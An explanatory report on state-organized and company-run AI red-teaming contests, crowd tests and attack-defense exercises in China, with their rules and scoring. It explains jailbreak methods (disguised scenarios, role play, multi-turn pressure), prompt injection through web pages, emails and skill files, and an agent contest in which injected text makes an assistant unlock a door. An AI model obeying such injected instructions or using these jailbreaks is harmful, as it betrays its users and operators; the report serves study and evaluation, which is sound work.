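# Government-organized red-teaming competitions and attack-defense exercises for large AI models in China

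## Background: attacks on large models and the Chinese agencies involved

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it, with the permission of its owner or a regulator, to find its weaknesses. In China, state bodies organize some of this work as competitions and drills. They invite security researchers, students and companies to attack large models (大模型), and they collect the findings. Large models are the AI systems behind chatbots, and developers train them on very large amounts of data. The events are modeled on two older Chinese practices, hacking contests and exercises in which authorized attackers try to break into working computer networks. They also borrow much of the vocabulary, including "vulnerability" (漏洞) for any weakness an attacker can exploit, although a weakness in a language model is often quite unlike an ordinary software bug.

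### How a chatbot product works, and where it fails

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Some later problems originate in this training. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), the introduction to a Chinese computing journal's special issue on large models and security, points out that developers cannot simply remove everything harmful from the training text, because detective novels and legal documents are full of crime, and removing them can damage the model's ability to tell good from bad. Another problem is that the model learns a set of probabilities, so its output varies and nobody can fully explain it.

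Developers then give the model safety training, which researchers usually call alignment. They show it examples of good answers, or have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust it to make the preferred kind more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. Drawing on research from Berkeley, *亦正亦邪大模型* gives two reasons why this training often fails. First, developers want the model to be both helpful and harmless, and a well-built request can set one goal against the other. Second, safety training generalizes much less widely than the original training. A model may understand a request in a rare language or a simple cipher but fail to refuse it, because its developers only taught it to refuse the plain version.

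Most products therefore add filters, or guardrails, outside the model. These check the user's request and the model's answer, and block or correct what they identify as harmful. Some filters are keyword lists and others are trained classifiers. The classifiers do badly on kinds of harm that were rare in their training data, so they miss some forbidden material and block some harmless questions.

Ordinary software surrounds all this: the app, the user accounts, the servers, and perhaps a database the model searches or tools it can operate. Alibaba Cloud's *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), a report on large-model security written with more than thirty other organizations, sorts the risks into training data, the model and its algorithms, the platform it runs on, and the application built on top. The last two matter more once a model can take actions as well as write text. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and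 colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model risks and how to govern them, recommends strict limits on permissions wherever a model can call other programs and carry out real operations.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. *大语言模型越狱攻击* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way around alignment and similar protective mechanisms.

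As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. When a user asks for the murderer's name, the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a short story in which a grandmother reads the final chapter aloud to a sick child, and the chatbot writes one that includes the name. The user is still asking for the same information, but the request now looks like creative writing, which the refusal training did not cover.

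The user in this example needed no access to the model's code. Liang, He and colleagues write more generally in *面向大语言模型的越狱攻击与防御综述* that jailbreak attackers can succeed without understanding the model's internal workings or its security mechanisms. This is a large part of why an open contest is feasible. More technical methods include automated searches for effective wording and direct changes to a model's parameters, but changing the parameters requires access that ordinary chatbot users do not have.

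In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, either by typing it or by hiding it in material the model will read. If the same chatbot summarizes web pages, a bookseller could hide a sentence on a page telling the chatbot to recommend one shop whatever the user asks. The attack may redirect the model to a new task, as in this case, or make it disclose the operator's confidential instructions. *亦正亦邪大模型* distinguishes jailbreaks, which target the safety mechanism, from prompt injection, which targets the instructions the model receives. The categories overlap because an injected instruction can also contain a jailbreak.

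### The people and the kinds of event

Companies can red-team their own models, but doing it by hand takes many people and a long time. To save time and labor, they can have one language model write attacks on another while a classifier grades the replies. According to *亦正亦邪大模型*, these automated attacks tend to become repetitive because the system keeps building on whatever worked before, and the methods then available usually tested only a single exchange. The classifier also makes mistakes. A large and varied group of human attackers is one plausible remedy.

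Such attackers are often white-hat hackers, security researchers who look for weaknesses with permission and report them. They take part in several kinds of events, which differ mostly in their targets.

A capture-the-flag contest uses an artificial target. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024), a study of Chinese hacking contests, describes two versions. In one, teams solve separate puzzles, each of which yields a hidden piece of data, the flag, that proves the hack worked. In the other, every team receives an identical system and must defend it while attacking everyone else's. Both take place on a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can do no real damage. In an exploit competition, by contrast, contestants must find previously unknown flaws in real products.

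An attack-defense exercise (攻防演练) is a drill on systems in use. The security company QiAnXin, which has helped run many of them, describes the procedure in its handbook for organizers, *紫队视角下的实战攻防演习组织* (2019). Attack teams of three to five people typically get one or two weeks. The organizer authorizes them in advance, records their screens and monitors their traffic, and expert judges confirm each result before awarding points. Attackers may not bribe the defenders or tap cables, and they may flood a system with traffic only if the organizer allows it. Afterwards, the organizer sends the defenders an analysis and follows up on repairs.

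In a crowd test (众测), many registered outsiders examine live products and report the vulnerabilities they find. The 2025 national test of large models took this form. A crowd test is close to a bug bounty, which *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) defines as a program in which an organization pays independent researchers for reporting flaws in its products.

Chinese sources differ in how they use team colors. In Western usage, the red team attacks and the blue team defends. Talbert (2026), in *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs*, notes that Chinese government agencies and major firms reverse these labels, while Chinese security blogs mostly keep them. QiAnXin also calls the attackers the red team, and it calls the organizers the purple team.

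### Two meanings of 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and in discussions of AI it covers two different official concerns. The first is that a model might produce content that the authorities forbid or regard as harmful. The second is that outsiders might break into a model or the software around it, steal data or take over its functions.

Chinese law addressed both network attacks and online conduct well before chatbots became an issue. Article 5 of the Cybersecurity Law (*中华人民共和国网络安全法*), passed in 2016 by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, commits the state to protecting critical information infrastructure from attack and intrusion. Article 6 commits it to promoting "core socialist values" and healthy conduct online. An English reader would expect a cybersecurity law to cover only the first.

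Researchers classify the safety risks of large models in different ways. *M3-SafetyBench*, by 杨, 程 and colleagues, is a set of tests for Chinese language models that divides its assessment into "content safety" and "functional safety". 贾 and colleagues divide risks by cause. Their "internal safety" covers failures that arise without any hostile act, such as invented facts or bias, and their "application security" covers harm that an outsider causes on purpose. Of the 523 cases they analyzed, 255 fell into the first group and 268 into the second. They drew the cases from research papers and incident records, so the near-even split doesn't show how often each kind happens in practice, but it does suggest that a contest built around attackers covers only part of the problem.

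A jailbreak falls under both meanings, since the method is an attack and the result is forbidden content. Events that target large models mix the two. Their vulnerability totals mean little without a breakdown by type, because they can include both a chatbot writing banned content, which may call for more safety training, and a server leaking user records, which may call for an ordinary software patch.

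### The Chinese agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public generative AI services, and providers must file with it before launching one. It also coordinates cybersecurity work across the government under Article 8 of the NPC Standing Committee's Cybersecurity Law. The CAC is both a state regulator and a Communist Party office, and its party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

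The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT) collects vulnerability reports and coordinates the response to them. It has a technical role, unlike the CAC, which is a regulator.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology and telecommunications industries and helps supervise cybersecurity. It runs a platform for vulnerability reports, separate from CNCERT's work.

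The Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority, organizes the yearly "Protect the Net" (护网) program of attack-defense exercises, which Talbert describes as a framework for national drills on live systems. The ministry also sponsors the Wangding Cup, a hacking competition whose largest edition drew more than 35,000 participants, according to Cary and Benincasa.

TC260 is the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. It does not inspect providers, but regulators and companies can use its documents to decide what a provider should test.

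### From network exercises to large models

National attack-defense exercises began in 2016 with only a handful of participating organizations. By 2019 more than a hundred were taking part, according to the security company QiAnXin, and provinces, cities and industry regulators were preparing their own drills. A later issue of the company's newsletter, *奇安信网络安全通讯* (2021), reviews five years of exercises, which is consistent with a 2016 start. QiAnXin sells services for these drills, so it has an incentive to stress their importance. It reports that in 56 exercises between 2018 and mid-2019, attackers showed they could gain control of more than 2,300 core systems and servers.

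China held hacking contests long before its policy on them changed in 2018. Cary and Benincasa found at least 129 contests in China since 2004, most of them after 2014, when Chinese teams' successes abroad had made hacking respectable at home and large technology companies began to sponsor contests. The government then grew uneasy about what those teams were revealing abroad. At the end of 2017 it told Chaitin, a Beijing security company, to stay out of foreign competitions, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others*. Chinese teams, which had previously dominated such events, were missing from the next Pwn2Own, a leading exploit competition in Vancouver.

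In June 2018 the CAC's party office and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions* (2018), translated into English by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The rules forbid giving foreigners sensitive information about vulnerabilities and require people who work on major state or military projects to report to the police when they enter a foreign contest, but they don't generally ban competing abroad. In China, organizers must avoid high-value prizes, and anyone who finds a flaw that may endanger national security or the public interest must promptly report it to the police and other relevant departments. The product's supplier must also be told.

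Under two further clauses of the notice, government departments should not, in principle, organize commercial contests, but the CAC, MIIT, the police and the education authorities should encourage contests that serve the public good. New America's *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors* (2018) interprets the notice as an attempt at control and as a sign of tension between commercial security work and government priorities. Enforcement of the limit on prize money was uneven. Cary and Benincasa note that China's most important exploit competitions, such as the Tianfu Cup, ignored it.

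Earlier contests concentrated on foreign products, but by 2025 the targets also included Chinese electric cars, phones and computers, Benincasa told the Insurance Journal (2025). Chinese AI models were a natural addition.

Large models began to draw this kind of attention in 2023. In July, the CAC published interim measures for generative AI services. In August, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies opened their models to attack at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, which Crouse (2023) covered in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. In November, Chinese and foreign experts at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen released a report that listed attacks on models among the risks of generative AI, according to 刘 and 李 (2023) in *数据投喂泄露隐私,算法生成虚假信息,大模型时代怎么防范安全风险?*. These events make it fairly clear when the concern arose in China,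 but it is harder to say when the first state-organized Chinese contest against large models took place.

Three years later, such events still had not clearly become routine. In 2026, after the national crowd test of 2025, 贾 and colleagues still urged the government to build a national environment for attack-defense experiments and to hold national AI exercises at regular intervals.

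## Who organizes the events and what each kind is meant to find

Chinese events that combine AI and hacking fall into four kinds: crowd tests of live products, attack-defense exercises, public jailbreak contests, and agent contests. The targets of an attack-defense exercise may include AI systems. In a public jailbreak contest, the entrants all attack one model that the organizer hosts. In an agent contest, the entrants build AI agents that do the hacking or the defending. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions.

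Organizers label all of these events "AI security", but they produce different evidence. A crowd test can show a developer that a product has a particular flaw. A jailbreak contest produces inputs that got past one model's safeguards, which its developer can use to strengthen the model. An attack-defense exercise tests whether the system withstands an attack and whether the defenders notice and respond to it. An agent contest mostly shows how well AI can hack, and its targets need not include any large models.

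### How closely the state is involved

Announcements of Chinese events usually rank the institutions behind them. The host (主办单位) formally backs the event, another institution (承办单位) often does the practical work, and a government agency may be listed above both as the "guiding" body (指导单位). Outsiders can't easily tell what this guidance involves. The agency may have set the aims and approved the rules, or done little more than allow its name to be used.

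State involvement is clearest when a government agency hosts the event. In September 2025, the cyberspace administrations and education departments of Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia organized a joint contest on AI security, as Cao reported in *Over 2,000 teams compete in AI-themed cybersecurity contest* (2025). The cyberspace administrations are the CAC's regional counterparts, so regulators ran this event themselves.

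On May 18, 2026, CNCERT announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative guided by several agencies, including the CAC, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). CNCERT is a state technical center, so the state is both guiding the work and doing it. If agencies were listed as guiding a company's contest, that would indicate much less state involvement.

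Official involvement is weakest when a company or professional society runs an event and an agency only endorses it, for instance by sending a speaker. An endorsement is not evidence that the agency will receive the findings. Some large contests have no agency among their hosts. For example, a company, an academic society and an industry association run the Global AI Defense Challenge.

The 2018 notice on hacking competitions discourages agencies from organizing commercial contests but encourages them to support public-interest ones, which gives them a reason to share the work. An agency that needs a company's platform and engineers can comply with both provisions by guiding an event or hosting it jointly with an association.

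### Crowd tests of live products

A crowd test examines the whole product that people use, including the filters, accounts and servers around the model. Testers can therefore find both jailbreaks and leaking databases. The purpose is to find flaws that the developer can repair. The national test of 2025 found 281 vulnerabilities.

The entrants are white-hat hackers who register beforehand. Registration matters more here than in a contest on an artificial target, because a tester who breaks into a live service may see real users' data or interrupt the service. The product's owner also has to consent. A government agency is well placed to get consent from competing developers, because they have little reason to open their products to the same outsiders on their own and all need to stay on good terms with the regulator.

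It is unclear whether a second national crowd test has taken place. The most likely candidate is the testing initiative that CNCERT announced in May 2026, but it may not be a crowd test. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, classifies it as a testing requirement "under deliberation", which fits a rule in preparation better than an event already held.

China Cybersecurity Week, an annual publicity campaign, would have been an obvious occasion to announce new crowd-test results. Ten government and party departments held the 2026 edition from September 14 to 20, and AI was one of its main themes. Xinhua's review of the week, *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026), covers a new version of TC260's framework for AI safety governance, a 120-gigabyte collection of Chinese text for training models, and a survey of minors' internet use. It also describes exhibits of guardrails for large models and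 a platform for supervising AI agents, but it mentions no crowd-test results. This is only weak evidence that none were announced, because one article about a week of nationwide events leaves most of them out.

### Public contests to jailbreak a hosted model

When the organizer hosts the target model, every entrant attacks the same version under the same conditions. This makes results easier to compare than in a crowd test, where a developer may update the product halfway through. But the hosted model may lack the commercial version's filters or have different ones, so an attack that succeeds in the contest may fail on the product.

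The closest confirmed example is one half of the Global AI Defense Challenge 2024, whose Chinese name, 全球AI攻防挑战赛, means "Global AI Attack and Defense Challenge." Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the Alipay payment app, hosted it with the China Society of Image and Graphics, an academic society, and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They launched it on September 7, 2024, with more than $75,000 in prizes, and invited technical experts and white-hat hackers to enter, according to PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024).

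In the track called "Vaccination for Text-to-Image Generative Models", entrants used a range of techniques to attack models that draw pictures from written descriptions. For example, a model that must not draw a certain cartoon mouse might refuse when the user names the character but comply when the user asks for a cheerful mouse with round black ears, red shorts and white gloves. The word "vaccination" suggests that developers expose a model to attacks in a controlled setting so that it can resist them later. The organizers said the whole competition was about defense strategies for applications of large models.

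Entrants in the other track built systems to detect tampering in financial documents, rather than attacking a model. PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Announces Winners Across Two Competition Tracks* (2024) reports more than 3,200 participants from 18 countries and regions. That total covers both tracks, so the number of people who attacked an image model was probably considerably smaller.

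The same three hosts launched another edition on July 10, 2025, as part of the competitions at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund. The prize pool had grown to more than $120,000, and the three tracks dealt with images, video and audio, according to Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025). The slogan, fighting "Bad AI with Good AI", sounds closer to detecting forgeries than to jailbreaking.

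All three documents are the organizers' own press releases, so they are good evidence of who hosted the contest and what it offered, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. The hosts include no regulator, so the contest shows that Chinese institutions stage public attacks on generative models, but not that the government does.

### Exercises and contests with AI systems among the targets

In an ordinary attack-defense exercise, the attackers look for any way into an organization's network, and a chatbot connected to a customer database is one more way in. They don't need to make it write anything forbidden if they can get it to release records or run a command, so this type of exercise mostly tests security against intruders.

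In Hong Kong, the police force's cybercrime bureau, the government's Digital Policy Office and the Hong Kong Internet Registration Corporation organized a three-day program of training and competition that ended on July 31, 2025. The program included AI security topics for the first time, according to the Hong Kong Police Force (2025). In the training, 130 practitioners from more than 50 organizations practiced finding vulnerabilities, strengthening defenses and responding to incidents in simulated scenarios. These simulations were very different from an attack on a working chatbot. About 1,400 people in more than 400 teams entered the competition.

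The organizers ran the program again in August 2026, adding a professional association as a partner. They wanted to make the industry better prepared and encourage cooperation between sectors, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Cyber Attack and Defence Elite Training cum Tournament 2026 successfully concludes* (2026). Both aims concern the defenders, and a program can meet them without finding a new flaw in any product.

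The contest that Beijing and its three neighbors held in September 2025 was larger and focused more on AI. More than 2,000 teams from across the country entered, and 100 reached the final in Beijing on September 19. The tasks covered data security in large models, information system security, adversarial samples, deepfake detection, and content security. An adversarial sample is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make a mistake, such as a few stickers on a road sign that make a car's camera misread it.

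Beijing's cyberspace administration described the goal as promoting innovative and secure uses of AI in government, industry, education and healthcare. Cao reports that the three first prizes went to Inner Mongolia University of Technology, Zhengzhou University of Light Industry and a research institute of the State Grid's Jibei power company, but does not mention prize money, judges or target models. Three days earlier, 118 employers had offered 5,161 cybersecurity jobs at a recruitment fair in the same city. The fair was a separate event, but it and the two university winners suggest that finding and training people was a large part of the competition's purpose.

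A national student competition in August 2026 had entrants work only on defense. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), a guide for the contestants, allowed each school to send up to three teams straight to the final on August 22. The teams rewrote the code of three protective programs on an AI cyber range, and the platform graded them automatically:

- **Poisoning detection.** The platform corrupts a random share of a training dataset, for example 10 percent, and the team's program has to pick out the corrupted items.
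- **Defense against model inversion.** An attacking program queries a model repeatedly and tries to reconstruct the data it learned from. The team's program has to prevent this or make the reconstruction worse.
- **Watermark detection.** The platform trains a model to leave a hidden mark in its output, which can help to prove ownership, and the team's program has to recover the mark.

The guide explains these tasks through accidents in specific industries. In one scenario, an attacker poisons the records used to forecast demand on a power grid, the model underestimates a city's summer peak by 30 percent, and the grid operator has to cut supply. In another, a mark painted on a pylon makes an inspection drone mistake it for a landing pad. The organizers hoped to improve protection in finance, power, medicine and similar fields, and to advance industry security standards. They listed prompt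 injection among the growing threats to AI, but none of the three tasks tested prompt injection or jailbreaks.

Large models became the focus of these competitions only recently. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier contest with separate tracks for deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition. None was about chatbots, and the report appeared in December 2022, when ChatGPT was just making them widely known.

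The organizers of the 2022 competition were Zhongguancun Laboratory, Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the AI security company RealAI, and the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team. The last appears to be the English name of the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, an institute under MIIT. If so, a ministry body was already helping to run attacks on AI systems in 2022, not just endorsing them, although a research institute's participation is weaker evidence of official policy than a regulator's would be.

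### Contests in which AI agents do the hacking

Tencent Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company, ran an agent contest in 2025 that is useful to compare with the later one in Hong Kong. Teams had to build agents based on language models that could carry out a cyberattack without human help. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) lists 238 teams and 518 people, including entrants from Carnegie Mellon, Imperial College London, Tsinghua, Alibaba and Huawei. The contest lasted seven days and had 14 stages. The university, whose own team came second, calls it China's first AI-focused challenge in penetration, the security industry's term for an authorized break-in.

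Hong Kong's "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" followed the next year with four hosts: the city's Digital Policy Office, the telecommunications company China Mobile Hong Kong, the Hong Kong Cybersecurity Professional Association, and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies (中国网络空间研究院). The academy, which some English texts call the China Institute of Cyberspace Studies, is a research institute under the CAC. The magazine 中国网信 (2026) calls all four joint hosts (联合主办) in its notice of the final for mainland readers, a stronger term than "guiding". The event was therefore agency-run, with one host from the city's government and another from the central regulator's research arm.

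The co-organizers included the police cybercrime bureau, the government-backed technology park Cyberport, the security company Venustech and the Hong Kong Productivity Council. The council's announcement, *40 Teams Gather in Hong Kong to Compete* (2026), is the fullest account of the rules and the teams. China Mobile Hong Kong built the platform and reported putting "substantial resources" into it. The prizes totaled HK$180,000 (about US$23,000), less than a third of what the Ant Group contest had offered in 2024. When they announced the final, the organizers did not name judges or say who was paying for the prizes.

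According to the Hong Kong Government's *Final round of inaugural "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" held today*, 290 teams from Hong Kong, the mainland and overseas entered the competition. A 12-hour online round in July reduced them to 40 teams of up to three people, with 20 teams from the mainland, 18 from Hong Kong and two from overseas. They met at Cyberport on August 23, 2026, for a four-hour final.

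The organizers gave the agents a simulated environment containing vulnerabilities of a kind already found in real systems, as well as simulated zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The agents had to gather information about the environment, find and exploit the weaknesses, and submit flags as proof.

In an invented example, the environment contains a fictional hotel's website. An agent maps the site and finds a page for resetting passwords. It works out that the page doesn't verify who is making the request, so it resets the manager's password, logs in, and copies the flag from a private file, which scores points for its team. A human in a traditional capture-the-flag contest would do much the same by hand, but more slowly.

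#### Why the result is not a measure of a Chinese model's safety

In this example, the attacker uses their own language model to attack the hotel's website. Nobody is trying to make the model write forbidden text, reveal its confidential instructions or obey a stranger. Sun, Hong Kong's Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, described the task similarly in *Speech by SITI at Opening Ceremony of AI x Cybersecurity Challenge*, saying contestants had to "identify vulnerabilities in simulated environments using AI".

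The incentives also differ from those of a safety test. If a language model refused to break into the hotel's website, a safety evaluator might count the refusal as good behavior, depending on whether the model had reason to believe the attack was authorized. In the contest, the team would lose points. Entrants therefore have a strong incentive to choose a model that cooperates, or to word their instructions so that it does. A high score doesn't show whether the model has had any safety training, or how good that training was.

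A team's score also depends on the software it wrote to let its model run tools, remember earlier steps and recover from mistakes. A skilled team can get much more out of the same model than a beginner can. The organizers' announcements do not identify the models that the agents used, so it is not known how many were Chinese.

A small change could turn the same setting into a safety test. To test the agents' resistance to prompt injection, the organizers could hide an instruction on the hotel's website for any visiting agent to send its operator's passwords to an outside address, and then record which agents obeyed. The published description of the tasks includes nothing like this, although the organizers listed model security, data poisoning and model theft among the threats that made the event timely.

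The Hong Kong Productivity Council advertised "autonomous defence by AI agents" in its announcement, but the abilities it listed were all attack skills: gathering information, discovering vulnerabilities and submitting flags. Agents may have defended something during the final, but the published evidence suggests that the contest rewarded breaking in.

The results could still matter for AI safety. If an agent can find and exploit a previously unknown flaw within four hours, a criminal with the same model might do so too, and evaluators regard this as a dangerous capability worth measuring. To measure it from the contest, outsiders would need to know which models took part, which flaws each one found and how much humans helped, but the announcements of the final include none of this information.

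The organizers' stated aims were different. The Hong Kong Government wanted to explore practical uses of AI in cyber defense and to encourage technical exchange between regions. In his speech, Sun called this an "AI versus AI" strategy, in which AI defends against risks that AI creates. Wang Jiang, head of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, spoke of identifying new talent. An official from the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong and the deputy head of Guangdong's cyberspace administration attended the opening, a sign of political support for these aims.

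### Confirmed events from 2022 to 2026

| Event and date | Organizer and state role | Target or task | Entrants | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Competition, 2022 | Zhongguancun Laboratory, an industrial cyber emergency team, Tsinghua and RealAI; public institutes among the organizers | Deepfakes, autonomous driving, face recognition | Teams in three tracks | Rules and leading teams' solutions |
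| Global AI Defense Challenge, September–November 2024 | Ant Group, an academic society and an industry association; no agency among the hosts | Text-to-image models; forged financial documents | More than 3,200 people in both tracks | Winners |
| National crowd test, 2025 | State-organized | Live large-model products | Registered white-hat hackers | 281 vulnerabilities |
| Hong Kong training and tournament, July 2025 | Police, Digital Policy Office and internet registry; agency-run | Simulated incidents, with AI security topics | 130 trainees; about 1,400 people in the tournament | Attendance |
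| Global AI Defense Challenge, from July 2025 | The same three hosts as in 2024 | Images, video and audio | Open competition | None confirmed |
| AI-themed contest in Beijing, September 2025 | Cyberspace and education authorities of four regions; agency-run | Large-model data security, adversarial samples, deepfakes, content security | More than 2,000 teams | Three first-prize winners |
| Tencent Cloud penetration challenge, 2025 | Tencent Cloud; company-run | Cyberattacks by AI agents | 238 teams, 518 people | Placing of one university's team |
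| National student AI security contest, August 2026 | No agency named in the contestants' guide | Defenses against poisoning and model inversion; watermark detection | Up to three teams per school | None confirmed |
| AI x Cybersecurity Challenge, Hong Kong, July–August 2026 | Digital Policy Office, the CAC's research institute, an association and China Mobile Hong Kong; agency-run | Simulated network, attacked by AI agents | 290 teams, 40 finalists | Number and origin of finalists |

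The list is probably incomplete. Mainland cities and provinces hold their own drills, and the Qiangwang Cup, a large national hacking contest, may have included AI tasks. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office is planning a third citywide attack-defense drill, which could include AI systems as targets.

Most of the published results are attendance figures and winners' names, which suit events meant to train people and attract attention. For the 2022 competition, Dong and colleagues also published the rules and the best teams' methods, so other researchers could study the attacks and defenses. The national crowd test is the only event in the table with a published count of flaws in live AI products.

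## How an attack is made, judged and scored

The rules on what entrants may do and how judges check it depend mainly on whether the target is a copy set up by the organizer or a product in use. The OpenClaw Security Attack and Defense Challenge, a 2026 contest on the Chinese company Alibaba's Tianchi competition platform, has detailed public rules for attacks on copies. It is part of a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and the rules IJCAI published name no government host. For live products, Tencent's *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025) explains how the Chinese internet company grades flaws that outsiders find in its services. Tencent runs a permanent bounty program rather than a contest, but the judges of a crowd test face many of the same decisions.

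### Access and rules

The organizers give every entrant the same environment, in which OpenClaw, an AI agent, can read email, browse the web and run code. They also supply simulated services for a smart home, an online shop's customer service desk and a company's office system. Entrants try to make the agent do something harmful and unauthorized, such as unlocking a door, paying too much or leaking data. They develop the attack on their own computers and then submit it.

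People who test Tencent's products work on the real services, so the company restricts what they may do. Anyone who takes user data or disrupts a service loses the reward and may face legal action. Tencent also limits how much proof a tester may collect. For example, someone who finds a way to read a database through a web form may copy only the first two characters of one field.

### Classes of attack

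The request for a story in which a grandmother reads out a novel's final chapter was a disguised scenario. Role play is similar, but the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who would not refuse. According to PR Newswire, the organizers of the Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 listed "target hijacking, scenario embedding, and logical nesting" among the techniques for attacking image models. "Scenario embedding" appears to be their name for the disguised scenario.

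In multi-turn pressure, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation. They might start with general questions, build on the model's answers, and keep arguing after a refusal. Each message may look acceptable by itself, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss the attack.

Entrants in the OpenClaw contest can carry out prompt injection through a web page, an email that looks like a reminder, or a "skill" (a file of instructions for using a tool). If the agent processes its email automatically, it reads the injected text without a user asking it to.

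Some attacks aim to exhaust computing resources. The attacker gets a chatbot to write an extremely long answer, or traps an agent in a loop, so that the operator pays for the wasted work and other users wait. Judges have to measure time or cost, because the text itself may be harmless. These attacks are also awkward to test on a live service.

Finally, some attacks exploit ordinary software flaws, such as one that lets a chat app user see someone else's conversations by changing a number in the web address. Tencent places its chatbot, Yuanbao, in the product tier with the highest rewards, so reporting a flaw that leaks its chat records could earn a lot. For now, Tencent doesn't accept reports that someone got a model to write improper text, so it pays nothing for that kind of jailbreak, even if it would win points in a contest.

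### Evidence and reproduction

Suppose an entrant in the OpenClaw contest wants the home assistant to unlock the front door. She writes a skill file, an email that looks like a delivery notice but contains the hostile request, and an instruction that gives the agent an everyday task. She runs the attack in the organizers' environment, which automatically logs every tool the agent uses. Then she submits the three items with the log.

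A scanning program first examines the skill file without running it, and the submission scores zero if the program finds obvious signs of malice. Next, the agent's underlying model checks the task instruction and can also reduce the score to zero. The organizers assess the log only if the submission passes both checks. The log must record the result and every tool and service call on a checklist. For example, the attack fails if the agent says it has opened the door but never called the lock service.

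This is a fairly strict test of whether the harmful act happened, but it gives the entrant a lot of control. She writes both the agent's task and the hostile email, whereas an outside attacker could probably only send the email. Her success would show that the agent can fail under these conditions, but a separate test would be needed to measure how easily an outsider could cause the same failure.

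When the target is a live product, judges usually try to repeat the attack themselves. Tencent requires a working demonstration that reproduces the flaw reliably, and it rates a report without one no higher than "medium". Reporters can explain or add to incomplete evidence up to five working days after the scoring.

A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so a judge who repeats a genuine jailbreak may get a refusal. Requiring reliable reproduction is therefore less suitable here than for most software, where it is sensible because the software normally responds the same way to the same input. It would be fairer to run the attack a fixed number of times, perhaps ten, and record how often it works.

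### Severity, duplicates and points

Tencent's reviewers acknowledge a report within one working day. They score the most dangerous flaws and those in core products within three working days, and the rest within seven. They consider how much the victim has to do, whether the attack works over the internet, and what access the attacker needs beforehand. They also consider how important the affected function is and how many people use it.

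The reviewers then award one or two points for a low-severity flaw, three to five for medium, six to eight for high, and nine or ten for severe. Tencent multiplies the points by a factor that depends on the product and the severity, and converts the result into money. A low-severity flaw in a minor product earns 20 to 40 yuan, and a severe one in a core product earns 12,870 to 14,300 yuan, or roughly US$2,000. Especially good reports of severe flaws in core products can earn another 30,000 yuan or more.

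Only the first person to report a flaw gets points. If one faulty component causes problems on many pages, Tencent generally counts one vulnerability and may raise the reward. When several flaws depend on one another, reviewers give one score based on the worst damage the combination can do.

These rules are harder to apply to jailbreaks. One entrant might get a chatbot to reveal a novel's ending by asking for a bedtime story, and another by asking for a stage play. In ordinary software, a reviewer could often trace both failures to the same piece of code, but a language model has no equivalent piece of code. Judges could group the attacks by technique or by forbidden topic, or count them as one if a single repair stops both. Each method could produce a different total, so the number of vulnerabilities an event reports depends partly on how its judges count.

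The OpenClaw contest discourages repetition through its scoring formula. Coverage, *C*, is the share of all possible targets that a team attacks successfully at least once. The team's success rate, *P*, is the share of its submitted samples that work. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

*F* = 2*CP* / (*C* + *P*)

If there are ten targets and a team submits ten successful attacks on the same one, *C* is 0.1, *P* is 1, and the team scores about 0.18. Another team submits 12 attacks, of which six work, each on a different target. Its *C* is 0.6, its *P* is 0.5, and it scores about 0.55, three times as much with fewer successes. However, the formula treats all targets as equally important, so a team gets the same credit for switching on a light as for unlocking a door if both are on the list.

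### Attack success rate and persistence

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total. If 1,000 attempts produce ten forbidden answers, the rate is 1 percent. An evaluator has to decide what counts as an attempt, because a conversation of 20 messages could be one attempt or 20.

To calculate a success rate, the organizer also has to know how many attempts failed. Crowd testers normally report only what worked, so their findings don't show whether a jailbreak took two tries or 2,000.

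A low rate can still mean that a persistent attacker will probably succeed. If each try works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The chance passes 50 percent at the 69th try and reaches 95 percent after about 300 tries, which a simple program could send automatically.

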